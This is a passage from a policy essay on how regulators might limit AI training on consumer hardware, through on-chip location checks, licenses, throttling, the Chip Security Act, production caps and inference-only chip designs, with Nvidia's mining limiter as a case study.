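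300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

away. Several servers together narrow the area. GPS would be a poor substitute, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, because its signals are too weak to get through data-center walls and are easy to fake.

The manufacturer has to put a private key and a protected signing area in each chip, and the server operator holds the public keys. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review by a computer scientist at the University of Chester, notes that the H100 already has a trusted execution environment that could do the signing. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

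Location checks were designed to counter smuggling, and they are too coarse for home devices. Each millisecond of signal delay can correspond to as much as 150 km, so a server could establish that a card is in Germany but not whether it is alone in a bedroom or in a warehouse with 37 others. The checks therefore do little about any of the four ways personal devices come within the thresholds: a single chip becomes fast enough, one owner collects many, many owners pool theirs, or regulators lower the threshold as training methods improve. At most, they could help officials keep a register of owners up to date.

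An expiring license does much more, because the chip stops working properly without it. The chip carries the authority's public key, a counter of the work it may still do, and a circuit that blocks or slows the chip when the counter reaches zero. To refill the counter, the chip generates a new random number each time and the authority signs it, so nobody can reuse an old license. James Petrie, who co-wrote the paper by O'Gara and colleagues, has published a design that scatters thousands of these circuits across the chip. Ansari estimates that each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100. In a version from the research organisation RAND, a chip with a lapsed license falls back to 1 percent of its speed. RAND compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme that unlocks processor features after the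 sale.

The licensing authority could be one regulator or a group of governments that must agree. Licenses work both on a single fast chip and on machines pooled by thousands of owners, since every machine needs its own license. They also let regulators tighten the limit on devices people already own, which no other response to algorithmic progress can do. The drawback is that someone other than the owner can switch off a private computer.

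Limits on linking chips target owners who collect many devices. O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs. The first is a fixed set of preauthorised chips that exchange data quickly with each other and only slowly with anything outside the set. The second is an adjustable cap on the number of chips each chip can connect to, which only an authority such as a regulator can change. Under this design, each chip has its own cryptographic identity and checks the identities of the chips it connects to. Encrypting the traffic between chips could enforce such a limit, because an unauthorised chip would lack the key to read the data. The H100 can already encrypt traffic to and from its host computer, but it would probably need more circuits to encrypt traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips.

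Link limits would suit a tool-only regime well in data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside. The outside link would be enough for the text that a finished model reads and writes but not for the updates that machines exchange during training, so the chips could run models but could not efficiently join a larger training run.

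Limits on communication between chips suit consumer hardware badly. Nvidia's current gaming cards have no NVLink and exchange data through the computer's general-purpose slots, which games also need. A cruder limit could block a card from working alongside others in the same computer, as the Chinese RTX 5090D reportedly does, but people could still link many computers with one card each or pool training over the internet. Ansari cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. In one such run, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A limit strict enough to prevent this would nearly cut the computer off from the internet.

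Signed reports provide evidence of a chip's activity without limiting its speed. The chip needs meters to record that activity and a protected area that signs the readings with the chip's private key. The regulator then verifies the readings with the public key. An H100 already counts its floating-point operations, but Ansari considers those counters the weakest basis for a control against someone determined to cheat, because firmware can access them and Nvidia built them for debugging. Software can also guess what kind of work a chip is doing. Classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but those tests took place in cooperative data centers, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against people who disguise their work.

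Reports might help officials detect training pooled across home computers. If thousands of these computers reported heavy training at the same hours, officials would have reason to look for a joint operation. But they would need a record of what every home computer had been doing, which would mostly be running games. O'Gara and colleagues also expect decentralised training to weaken reports and link limits more than licenses, because it becomes hard to tell how many machines belong to one run.

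A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would combine most of these functions. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor, called the guarantee processor, which would handle all data entering or leaving the chip. The guarantee processor could count operations, require a license, restrict connections and sign reports, and it could accept new rules after the sale. Several governments could jointly control these updates. Opening the enclosure would erase the secrets stored inside and might permanently disable the chip. Nobody has measured how much a chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through the guarantee processor.

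The newest proposal is to slow a chip when it does forbidden work. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, describe four small circuits, designed at Princeton, that would do this. They did not build the circuits in silicon. They simulated an Nvidia A100 running parts of a language model and reduced one memory resource at a time, to as little as an eighth of its normal level. A language model first processes the whole prompt and then generates its answer piece by piece, and different controls affect each stage. Shrinking the chip's main shared cache to an eighth of its size made processing 80 percent slower but generation only 3 percent slower. Making the same cache eight times slower to respond slowed generation more than processing.

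Each control needs at most about 11,000 extra one-bit memory cells, which is negligible on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Each takes effect within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Of six other programs, from scientific computing to graphics, all but one physics simulation slowed down much less than the language model.

The simulation leaves two gaps for a tool-only regime. It covered inference, which the regime would mostly permit, but not training, which it would restrict. The controls that slow prompt reading would probably slow training too, because prompt reading and training both consist largely of big matrix multiplications. The harder gap is detecting restricted work, which Ma and Forzani leave to others. Either the chip would have to classify its own work, or an outside authority would have to send it a signed order to slow down. Nvidia's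 Lite Hash Rate limiter, which slowed cryptocurrency mining on gaming cards, only had to recognise a few well-known calculations. Restricted AI work would be harder to recognise, because gaming cards also do matrix multiplication for ordinary reasons, such as sharpening the picture with AI. If detection worked, throttling would be the best answer to a single chip that has become too fast, since the card could stay fast for games. Regulators could also respond to falling compute requirements by tightening the rules on which work is forbidden.

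### The same features in a home

Researchers designed nearly all of these features for data centers, which have few owners, permanent connections and buildings that inspectors can visit. Ansari argues that protection there need not be perfect. For companies and private groups, it only has to make cheating cost more than complying. If a government tampers with its own chips, inspectors should later be able to find traces. Ansari compares this to nuclear inspections, where evidence of tampering is valuable because inspectors come to look for it.

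A gaming PC stays in its owner's possession for years, and nobody comes. RAND found that the H100's existing protections do not defend the chip's operation against physical attack, and a gaming card would presumably get cheaper protections. Visits by inspectors would achieve little. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, a report on the international uses of flexHEGs, calculate the odds of catching compromised chips by random sampling as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of chips inspected and n the number compromised. Suppose that inspectors examined one home card in a thousand every year. Somebody with 38 altered cards, enough for a covered chip cluster, would run a risk of

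1 − 0.999^38 ≈ 3.7 percent

a year. If there were 100 million such cards in use, the inspectors would have to make 100,000 checks a year to achieve even that.

Devices also go offline, and a chip without a connection cannot complete a location check. Regulators have to decide whether such a chip should keep working. If it stops, people lose the use of their computers during internet outages or long trips. If it keeps working, someone can evade the check by disconnecting the device. Even for data-center chips, IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that timed checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in storage.

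Licenses handle this better because they can expire after a certain amount of work instead of a certain time. The allowance would have to be generous, though, since a person who plays games four hours a day uses the card a sixth of the time. If the license permits that much full-speed work of any kind, someone breaking the rules can use the whole allowance for training. Matching 38 cards that run day and night would then take 228 cards, which is a large obstacle for one person but a small one for a pool of thousands of volunteers.

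People also sell used cards to strangers, so a license tied to the buyer's name would either stop working or need a transfer procedure. A license tied to the chip would survive the sale but wouldn't show who has 38 chips.

Control features are in some respects technically easier to build into phones, because phones are nearly always online and their makers already control what software starts up. But Ansari cites tests that found flaws and crashes in systems built on TrustZone, the protected area in many phone processors. Phones also need controls less. A phone whose AI processor does 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 320, or 0.02 H100-equivalents, and it would take more than 790 such phones to exceed the limit for a covered chip cluster. Phones matter only if very many owners pool them or if the threshold falls a long way.

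### How long it would take

In a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. Ansari repeats these figures and rates twenty mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. The features that an international agreement would need most were rated the least mature.

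| Feature | Ansari's rating (mostly for data centers) | Main obstacle on home devices |
|---|---|---|
| Timed location checks | Near-term in software; needs R&D if the hardware must resist tampering | Cannot tell one home from a warehouse nearby |
| Expiring licenses and off-switches | Needs R&D | Generous allowances, long periods offline |
| Link limits on the chip | Speculative | Ordinary internet connections suffice for pooled training |
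| Signed counts of computing | Needs R&D | Somebody has to check reports from millions of owners |
| Remote slowing or disabling | Needs R&D; politically speculative | Telling training apart from games |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is similarly cautious and concludes that the vast majority of the methods it covers need years of research first. The exception is one form of flexHEG, which engineers could probably design and test in less than two years and then fit to existing chips. Technicians would need physical access to the chips to add a secure enclosure, which is feasible for every server in a data center but not for every gaming PC.

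For home devices a regulator would have to wait until people replaced them. Suppose that the feature ships only in new devices and that people replace a tenth of the stock each year. If the devices they replace are a random selection, the share without the feature after t years is 0.9^t, and after five years it is

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

so 59 percent of devices still lack it. If people always replaced their oldest devices first, the figure would be 50 percent. With random replacement it takes 6.6 years to reach half and almost 22 years to get down to a tenth. These times start when the first new devices reach the shops. Counting from the day a government orders the feature, and allowing 18 months to four years for development, between 69 and 90 percent would lack it after five years.

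The feature would cover a somewhat larger share of the stock if regulators counted computing power instead of devices, because new cards are faster. If speeds rise 1.3-fold a year, the 59 percent of old devices that remain would hold at most 37 percent of the computing power. But algorithmic progress makes old cards more useful for training. If algorithms improve 3× a year, one card can do after five years what took 243 such cards at the start. The remaining old cards would then be about 140 times as useful for training as the full old stock was when the feature appeared. The gain on home hardware may be smaller, because many new methods help mainly large training runs. Anybody who wanted to avoid the feature could buy used cards.

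Aarne and Petrie work on flexHEGs and have reason to want them widely used, yet they conclude that governments could probably exempt consumer GPUs. They argue that intelligence agencies and data-center inspections would catch a state or large company using gaming cards at scale, and that there are too few such cards for one buyer to stockpile enough unnoticed. Small-time criminals could get some computing power, but as long as flexHEGs protect the weights (the trained parameters) of powerful models, they couldn't get those. Even if small amounts of computing turn out to be dangerous, Aarne and Petrie advise against adding flexHEGs to consumer chips, because nobody could recall the old chips and the world would have to rely on police and intelligence work anyway.

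Aarne and Petrie's argument about the old stock of chips also applies to a tool-only regime, but their reassurance mostly doesn't. They want to govern the most advanced models of the day, and they expect developers with large amounts of computing to stay ahead and use their better models to defend against everyone else's. A tool-only regime forbids those better models, so the defenders' models stop improving while home hardware catches up. A home-built or pooled model that exceeded the regime's fixed cap could be the most capable in the world.

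The estimates by Aarne, Fist and Withers for building control features into data-center chips add up to between five and a half and eight years. That may be too long. If a limit of 16 H100-equivalents is lowered to match algorithmic progress of 3× a year, it reaches the speed of one RTX 5090 in 3.3 years.

Only location checks are ready sooner. The most recent assessment of them, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), concluded that regulators could introduce them for AI chips at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". The checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET also found significant shortcomings, which it believes have received too little attention, and recommended physical inspections to follow up the leads. It would let companies try out their own methods first and then have a certified third party run the servers. CSET also wants one organisation to be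 responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. That is manageable for chips in servers, but for gaming cards it would mean recording every private sale.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States is closer than any other government to requiring such a feature, though only for exports. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, and a committee approved it 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June 2026 Representative Huizenga of Michigan offered it as an amendment to the annual defense bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reported on 18 November that lawmakers were still negotiating its place in that bill and that the final text was due in December. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a slate of bills against chip sales to China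 in the defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico. The Act had not become law by then.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad. The term includes location checks that use timed signals, regular visits to the customer's site, and a statement by an American company that it still controls the chips. Some exporters might therefore comply without adding any new feature to the chip.

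The Chip Security Act does not cover gaming cards. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) defines covered products by export class, and the RTX 5090 is fast enough to fall into one of those classes. But the June 2026 text excludes chips that their makers neither designed nor marketed for AI data centers. It also excludes every chip inside the United States, so an American gamer's card would be exempt on both grounds.

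The Chip Security Act does not require kill switches, geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area) or location features that need physical changes to the hardware. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, calls this an explicit ban on kill switches in *The Chip Security Act*, its defense of the bill. That goes too far, because the relevant clause means only that the Act itself does not require them, and another clause preserves the Commerce Department's other enforcement powers.

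The bill has also become narrower. The July 2025 draft, a marked-up revision, shows that an earlier version ordered a study of ways to verify what a chip is running and to change how illicitly acquired chips work. The June 2026 text mentions neither function, though a tool-only regime would need both. Rehman notes that the deadline for the first mechanisms went from 180 days to one year and that improved ones might not become mandatory until about four years after the Act passes.

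Chip companies and the bill's supporters disagree over whether even the location checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a cosponsor who once designed chips, says the reaction of Nvidia's staff in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

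This is one politician's account of private conversations about his own bill, so it is weak evidence by itself. But it fits what IAPS and CSET found, and in December 2025 Nvidia announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. Both sides may be right, because a chip can easily respond to a timed signal, but protecting its key from an owner who wants to fake the response is much harder. The dispute concerns only data-center chips.

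In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he also wanted to stop chips from starting up without a proper export license. The Act does not require this, but he plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced GPUs. Depending on how it defines "advanced", that bill could be the first to apply expiring licenses to gaming cards.

### When a key leaks

Control features add a risk that ordinary chips do not have, because their keys can leak. A leaked device key compromises one chip, whose owner could then fake its location or reports. A leak of an authority's private key would be far more dangerous, because anyone who obtained it could issue unlimited licenses, defeating the control, or order any chip that accepts the key to slow down or stop. If gaming PCs and phones had these features, such orders could affect hundreds of millions of machines, including those in hospitals,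 schools and small businesses.

A leaked key would also be hard to replace. In Petrie's design, the public key is part of the chip's permanent memory, which makes it difficult to tamper with and impossible to update. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, likewise notes that if a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the owner needs new hardware. Flaws are also likely, since researchers have repeatedly broken into SGX, the protected area in Intel's processors, despite years of repairs. A cloud company can patch or replace its servers within months, but many home users never install firmware updates, and some devices stop getting them while still in use.

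One proposed safeguard is to require several governments to sign each license, so that no single thief or ruler could misuse the system. But Ansari notes that it is still unresolved what should happen when one signatory does not respond, and a wrong choice could stop every licensed device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs each supply a guarantee processor and that the chip work only if the two agree. They accept that this duplication could raise the cost of security from, say, 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent. They also favour open designs, because commercial chip makers tend to rush security work and buyers can seldom judge the result. They warn that even an open design could hide a deliberate weakness. Some people suspect the US National Security Agency of having put such weaknesses into two past encryption standards.

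These safeguards would be easier to justify on a machine like Nvidia's DGX Station, which has far fewer buyers than a gaming card and whose data-center chip may already have many of the necessary parts. If a feature shipped with the first units, there would also be no large stock of older machines without it. On gaming cards and phones, almost all the people put at risk by a leaked key would be people who never meant to train a model.

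## Limiting what consumer chips can do or how many are made

Control features depend on keys, which can leak. Regulators could avoid that risk by having manufacturers build consumer chips with less capacity or make fewer of them. Neither approach would make devices send data about their owners or let an authority switch them off.

Proposals to limit consumer chips often conflate three kinds of limit. A speed ceiling caps the TPP of each chip. A selective limit restricts something that AI training needs, such as matrix arithmetic, memory or fast links between chips, while sparing games and everyday software. A quantity limit restricts total sales through a tax or tradable permits, without changing the chips themselves.

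A speed ceiling keeps a single gaming card from matching a data-center chip, but buyers can make up for it by using more cards. A selective limit makes every card worse for training, no matter how many someone buys. A quantity limit only matters if someone training a model needs a noticeable share of the world's devices, since a buyer who needs forty cards will pay more for them.

### What Plan A proposes for phones and computers

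The most specific proposal combines a selective limit with a quantity limit. It comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in July 2026 and call Plan A. Plan A is a slowdown plan, not a tool-only regime. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both can inspect, and then gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capability until superintelligence arrives in 2040.

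*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Plan A's provisions for ordinary devices. Alexander contributed some of the plan's text, so he is sympathetic to it. He says the planners estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. The Chinese government could perhaps enlist that many, but not secretly, so today's devices need no limit.

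The planners worry that AI could later set off an economic boom in which factories make far more consumer hardware. If production seemed to be heading for about twice today's level, governments would require tradable permits for ordinary chips, or require makers to redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI. Governments could also combine the two by requiring permits for unmodified chips and allowing unlimited sales of redesigned ones. This would give makers a commercial reason to redesign, which a plain order would not. Alexander expects redesign to be the eventual solution, with a tax used until then. People would keep their devices and would not need a license to own one.

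In Plan A, these measures only have to last about a decade. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that better chips and methods may one day let academic-grade hardware train a dangerous model, and that stopping this entirely could take "authoritarian-seeming interventions." The planners would rather finish their work before then. A tool-only regime has no planned end, so its limits on consumer chips would have to last indefinitely.

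### Does the trigger fit?

The 5 to 10 percent figure looks high. An RTX 5090 running in FP8 at half its peak speed performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. If home cards worked together as efficiently as chips in a data center, about 7,600 of them, a tiny fraction of the world's devices, could perform 10^26 FLOP in a year. The planners must therefore be assuming a much larger future model, huge losses from linking slow machines, or both. Large losses are plausible, since Alexander cites delays and memory shortages, and says that the largest decentralized training run so far reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, even with dedicated AI chips.

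A quantity trigger designed around the frontier would protect Plan A but do almost nothing for a tool-only regime like the MIRI draft. The draft would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, which 76 such cards could reach in a year, or several hundred if pooling wastes most of their speed. Doubling or halving world production of phones and laptops would make no difference to someone who needs several hundred cards.

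Algorithmic progress also undermines the trigger. Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year while consumer devices get 1.3 times faster. The share of devices needed to train a model with that capability would then shrink 3.9-fold each year. After three years, a share of 5 to 10 percent would fall to 0.08 to 0.17 percent, or roughly one device in 600 to 1,200, even if the number of devices stayed the same. Plan A counters this in two ways, since it tries to slow algorithmic research and monitored laboratories keep moving ahead of home-made models. A regime with a fixed cap can only slow the research.

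A tool-only regime has one advantage, because it forbids the very capable AI that would cause the boom the planners worry about. If the regime holds, consumer chip production probably won't explode.

### Will consumer computing double only by the mid-2030s?

Alexander says that at current growth rates consumer hardware will reach twice today's level in the mid-2030s. He gives no source. Doubling between 2026 and 2035 implies growth of

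2^(1/9) − 1 ≈ 8 percent a year

How reasonable that is depends on whether he counts devices or total computing power. As a forecast of devices it may even be generous, because sales of phones and PCs have been roughly flat for years. Computing power could grow faster. The same essay says the price of a FLOP on AI chips falls 30 percent a year. If that held for consumer chips and spending stayed the same, the computing power people bought would grow 1/0.7 = 1.43-fold each year and double in under two years. At the 1.3-fold rate used earlier, it would double in 2.6 years.

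Gaming cards support the slower forecast. Nvidia's RTX 4090, launched in October 2022, has a TPP of about 5,285, and the RTX 5090, launched in January 2025, has 6,704. That is growth of only 11 percent a year, at which TPP would double in 6.7 years. The list price rose by nearly the same proportion as TPP, from $1,599 to $1,999.

The mid-2030s date could be right for gaming cards but several years too late for everything else, including ordinary laptops. Around 2023 a typical AI processor in a new laptop did about 10 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and a year later Microsoft required 40 trillion for its Copilot+ label. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, notes that millions of laptops now contain AI accelerators that sit idle most of the day. Expensive memory could slow this trend. Chip Briefing's *Weekly*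 summarizes a Financial Times piece saying that high memory chip prices are reducing demand for phones.

The forecast also concerns yearly production, whereas a trainer could draw on every device in use. Suppose that devices last ten years and that the computing power sold each year has been growing 1.3-fold. All the devices in use then hold as much computing power as

1 + 1/1.3 + 1/1.3² + … + 1/1.3⁹ ≈ 4.0

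years of current sales. If a government freezes yearly sales at today's level, that figure still climbs to 10 over the following decade, as new devices replace slow old ones. The freeze lets total computing power grow 2.5-fold, and waiting until production has doubled lets it grow about fivefold.

### A tax or permits

A tax fixes the extra price and lets buyers decide the quantity, while cap-and-trade permits fix the quantity and let the market set the price, though Alexander discusses the two almost interchangeably. A standard result in economics, from Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities*, is that fixing the quantity works better when harm rises steeply beyond some point, and fixing the price when it rises gradually. Plan A's trigger is based on the assumption that such a point exists, so permits suit it better. Without a clear danger point, a tax would be simpler and easier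 to repeal.

Whether permits cover devices or TPP matters more than that choice. If each device needs one permit, the permit for a cheap phone costs as much as the one for a gaming computer. If each unit of TPP needs one, the permits for an RTX 5090 cost 21 times as much as those for a phone with a TPP of 320. Basing permits on TPP therefore puts more of the cost on powerful hardware and keeps phones affordable.

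Either way, consumer chips could become much more expensive. Suppose that demand falls 1.5 percent for every 1 percent rise in price. If sales would otherwise double, holding them at today's level would take a price 2^(1/1.5) ≈ 1.59 times higher, a surcharge of almost 60 percent. The surcharge would be larger if buyers are less sensitive to price. It would also do little to deter someone building a covered chip cluster. Thirty-eight RTX 5090s, enough for such a cluster, cost about $76,000 at launch prices. The surcharge would add about $45,000, and the total would still be a quarter of what 16 H100s cost. People buying chips only to play games would pay nearly all of the surcharge.

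Plan A's permit scheme for robots suggests what negotiating permits for consumer chips would be like. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly sympathetic review on LessWrong, quotes the plan's cap on robots and computing, under which an American robot permit costs on the order of $200,000 by 2032. The reviewer thinks the robot cap would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. Equal shares per person would cut into China's lead over the United States, Washington would object to shares based on existing numbers, and the parties would fight over what counts as a robot. Permits for consumer chips would raise the same disputes about shares and definitions, and would involve many more countries, since every country buys phones.

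### A ceiling on speed

A performance ceiling is far easier to run than a production cap, because a laboratory only has to test a sample of each new product and compare one number with the ceiling. Nvidia's RTX 5090D shows that makers can comply quickly. If regulators set the ceiling at the speed of today's RTX 5090, buyers could still get the performance available now, and no gaming card would cross the threshold of 1 H100-equivalent.

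One commenter on Astral Codex Ten would rather go back to the chip speeds of 10 or 20 years ago than own a chip with functions artificially removed.

The trouble starts when better training methods make a fixed speed more dangerous. To hold the risk from one card constant, the ceiling would have to fall as fast as the compute requirement does. At 3× a year, an allowance that starts at the RTX 5090's 6,704 TPP drops to today's phone level of 320 in

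ln(6,704 ÷ 320) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.8 years

No legislature is going to order that, and it would apply only to new cards. A ceiling is therefore a reasonable response to faster hardware but a poor one to algorithmic progress, which is happening more quickly.

### Good at running models, poor at training them

Limiting consumer chips creates a problem for a tool-only regime that Plan A mostly avoids. The regime lets people keep their AI tools, and more and more of those tools run on the owner's device. Brookings' *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC* describes a future in which companies train the core models centrally and phones and laptops run smaller ones. Hazy Research wants the United States to treat this as a national advantage and split the work between local devices and the cloud. A limit that stops home devices from training models would still have to let them run AI tools.

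The type of arithmetic a chip does not separate AI from graphics, or training from inference. To run a language model, which is called inference, a chip multiplies the input by large tables of numbers called weights. To train one, it does the same multiplications, then works backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change, and updates the weights. Several commenters on Astral Codex Ten object that AI and graphics both use linear algebra, so a chip that cannot do it is hardly a chip. They are right about the shared mathematics, but training and inference make different demands on a chip, and a designer can exploit the difference.

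Take a model with 40 billion weights, stored in 4 bits each, so that it fills 20 GB of an RTX 5090's 32 GB. To produce each token (a word or part of one), the card reads every weight from memory once and performs about two operations per weight. It can read 1,792 GB a second, so at best it produces

1,792 ÷ 20 ≈ 90 tokens a second

and the arithmetic for that comes to 90 × 2 × 40 × 10^9 ≈ 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That is less than 2 percent of the 419 TFLOP/s that the card can do. For one person chatting with a model, memory speed decides everything and the matrix units are mostly idle. Training uses the matrix units hard.

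So a maker could leave the matrix units out. The card's ordinary graphics cores would still deliver about 105 TFLOP/s, a quarter of the card's current speed in FP16 and an eighth of its speed in FP8. Answers would appear as fast as before, but reading a 10,000-token document would take about eight seconds instead of two. Apple's Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra chip already works this way. It has nearly half the RTX 5090's memory speed and about an eighth of its TPP, and enthusiasts buy it to run large models. The market is moving away from this design, though. In 2025 Apple put matrix units into the graphics cores of its next chip, the M5, largely because owners wanted faster prompt reading.

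Games would lose more than chatbots. Nvidia's DLSS feature draws each frame at low resolution and uses a neural network to fill in the rest, and the newest cards also use one to generate whole frames. If this work took 1.5 milliseconds per frame on the matrix units, it would take at least 6 on the graphics cores, out of the 8.3 available at 120 frames a second. Games would still run, but at lower resolution or frame rates. Image and video generators would slow down about as much as training, because they also rely on matrix arithmetic.

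In return, home training becomes four to eight times slower. If progress is 3× a year, that is a delay of 15 to 23 months. At the 20× a year that Scher expects for catching up with existing models, the delay is six to eight months.

Limiting the memory on consumer cards would hurt lawful users most, even though training needs much more memory than inference. Common training methods store 16 bytes per weight: a 16-bit copy of the weight, a 16-bit correction, a more precise 32-bit copy, and two 32-bit running averages of past corrections. Inference can take half a byte per weight. A 32 GB card can therefore hold a model of up to 64 billion weights for inference, but only about 2 billion for ordinary training. Halving the memory would halve both numbers. Someone training on many cards could split the model across twice as many, but someone running a lawful model on a single card could find that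 it no longer fits.

Consumer chips could also be limited to low-precision arithmetic. Many AI processors in phones work mainly with 8-bit integers, which work well for inference but poorly for ordinary training. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with lower-precision numbers, and gaming cards need precise floating-point arithmetic to render graphics.

Even a chip perfectly restricted to inference could still help with training. Reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, has a model attempt a problem many times and then adjusts the weights toward the attempts that worked. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference. In 2025, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, by having machines around the world generate attempts while a central cluster updated the weights. Inference also produces the text used for distillation.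 A commenter on Astral Codex Ten asks whether regulators would start licensing home computers if training moved further in this direction, a concern that Plan A's proposal to redesign chips does not adequately address.

The regime would also have to decide whether it wants chips that cannot train, since these would block the runs below 10^22 FLOP that the MIRI draft allows anyone to do. Students, researchers and hobbyists use such runs to build narrow models and adapt open ones, which is the kind of AI a tool-only regime is supposed to keep. It would be hard to design chips that block only forbidden training, because a lawful small run is hard to distinguish from one small part of a forbidden large one.

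### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to limit one kind of computing on its gaming cards. In early 2021 people were buying the cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose miners earned coins by doing repetitive calculations, and gamers could not find any at list price. In February Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. The limiter did not affect games. At the same time, Nvidia launched a separate line of cards for miners, without display outputs. It said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware protected the limiter. In May it extended the limiter to newly made versions of its faster cards, which it labelled Lite Hash Rate, or LHR.

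| Date | What happened | Ethereum speed, compared with an unlimited card |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | RTX 3060 goes on sale with the limiter | about 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases a test driver that removes the limiter by mistake, then withdraws it | full speed in some setups |
| May 2021 | Nvidia begins shipping LHR versions of the RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 | about 50% |
| August 2021 | Independent mining software defeats the limiter in part | about 70% |
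| May 2022 | Independent mining software defeats it on most cards | about 100% |
| September 2022 | Ethereum stops using mining | no longer matters |

The limiter worked fully on the faster cards for about three months and partly for about a year. New software was enough to bypass it, without any changes to the chips. In February 2022, hackers who had stolen files from Nvidia demanded that the company remove the limiter.

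Nvidia's limiter had no clear effect on card prices. The value of mining seems to have driven them throughout. According to the German website 3DCenter, which tracked shop prices, Nvidia's cards sold for about three times their list price in mid-May 2021 and about one and a half times by August. But prices for AMD's cards also fell, from about twice the list price to about one and a half times, although AMD had declined to restrict any use of its cards. Over the same weeks, the price of Ethereum's currency roughly halved and China cracked down on mining. Cards returned to about list price in mid-2022, after the currency had crashed again and software had completely defeated the limiter.

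Some of this also applies to AI training. If a limiter works by recognizing a workload, people have a reason to disguise that workload, and with millions of cards in private hands they have plenty of hardware to experiment on. A manufacturer can also disable its own limiter by mistake. Older cards without the restriction stay on the market, and in 2021 sellers advertised them as unrestricted.

AI training is harder to limit than Ethereum mining was, for two reasons. Mining was one fixed calculation, while training methods change constantly and resemble both graphics and permitted inference. Halving a miner's speed also halved their income, but someone training an illegal model may not care about the cost.

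Two other differences make AI use easier to limit than mining. First, every unlocked mining card earned money at once, so a whole industry worked on unlocking them. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten found that renting out an RTX 4070 for AI training would earn a few dollars a month, barely more than the electricity would cost. That could change under a training cap, which would make unmonitored computing scarce and valuable. Second, Nvidia's mining limiter restricted a chip that still had its full capabilities. If a maker leaves the matrix units out of the silicon, no software can put them back. For many years, Nvidia's gaming cards have done double-precision arithmetic, which scientists need, at a small fraction of the speed of its data-center chips, and software fixes like those used for mining have not closed that gap. This suggests that physical limits hold better than software ones, though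 they are easier to apply to double precision because games don't need it.

### Control at the factory

All these limits can apply during manufacture, before anyone owns the chip. An inspector could test samples against a speed ceiling, check a design for matrix units, or count the silicon wafers used. Alexander compares this to the American rules for medicines such as Xanax, which require factories to register and submit to inspection and which most people never notice. He argues that chip factories would be even easier to regulate, because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

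That figure makes the case for consumer chips look stronger than it is, because phones and gaming cards do not need chips from the newest factories. In 2020, Samsung used an older production line to make Nvidia's RTX 3090, which has about a third of the RTX 5090's TPP. Intel makes many of its own processors, and SMIC in China makes phone chips for Huawei. Inspectors would have to cover all of these manufacturers and look at billions of chips a year instead of millions.

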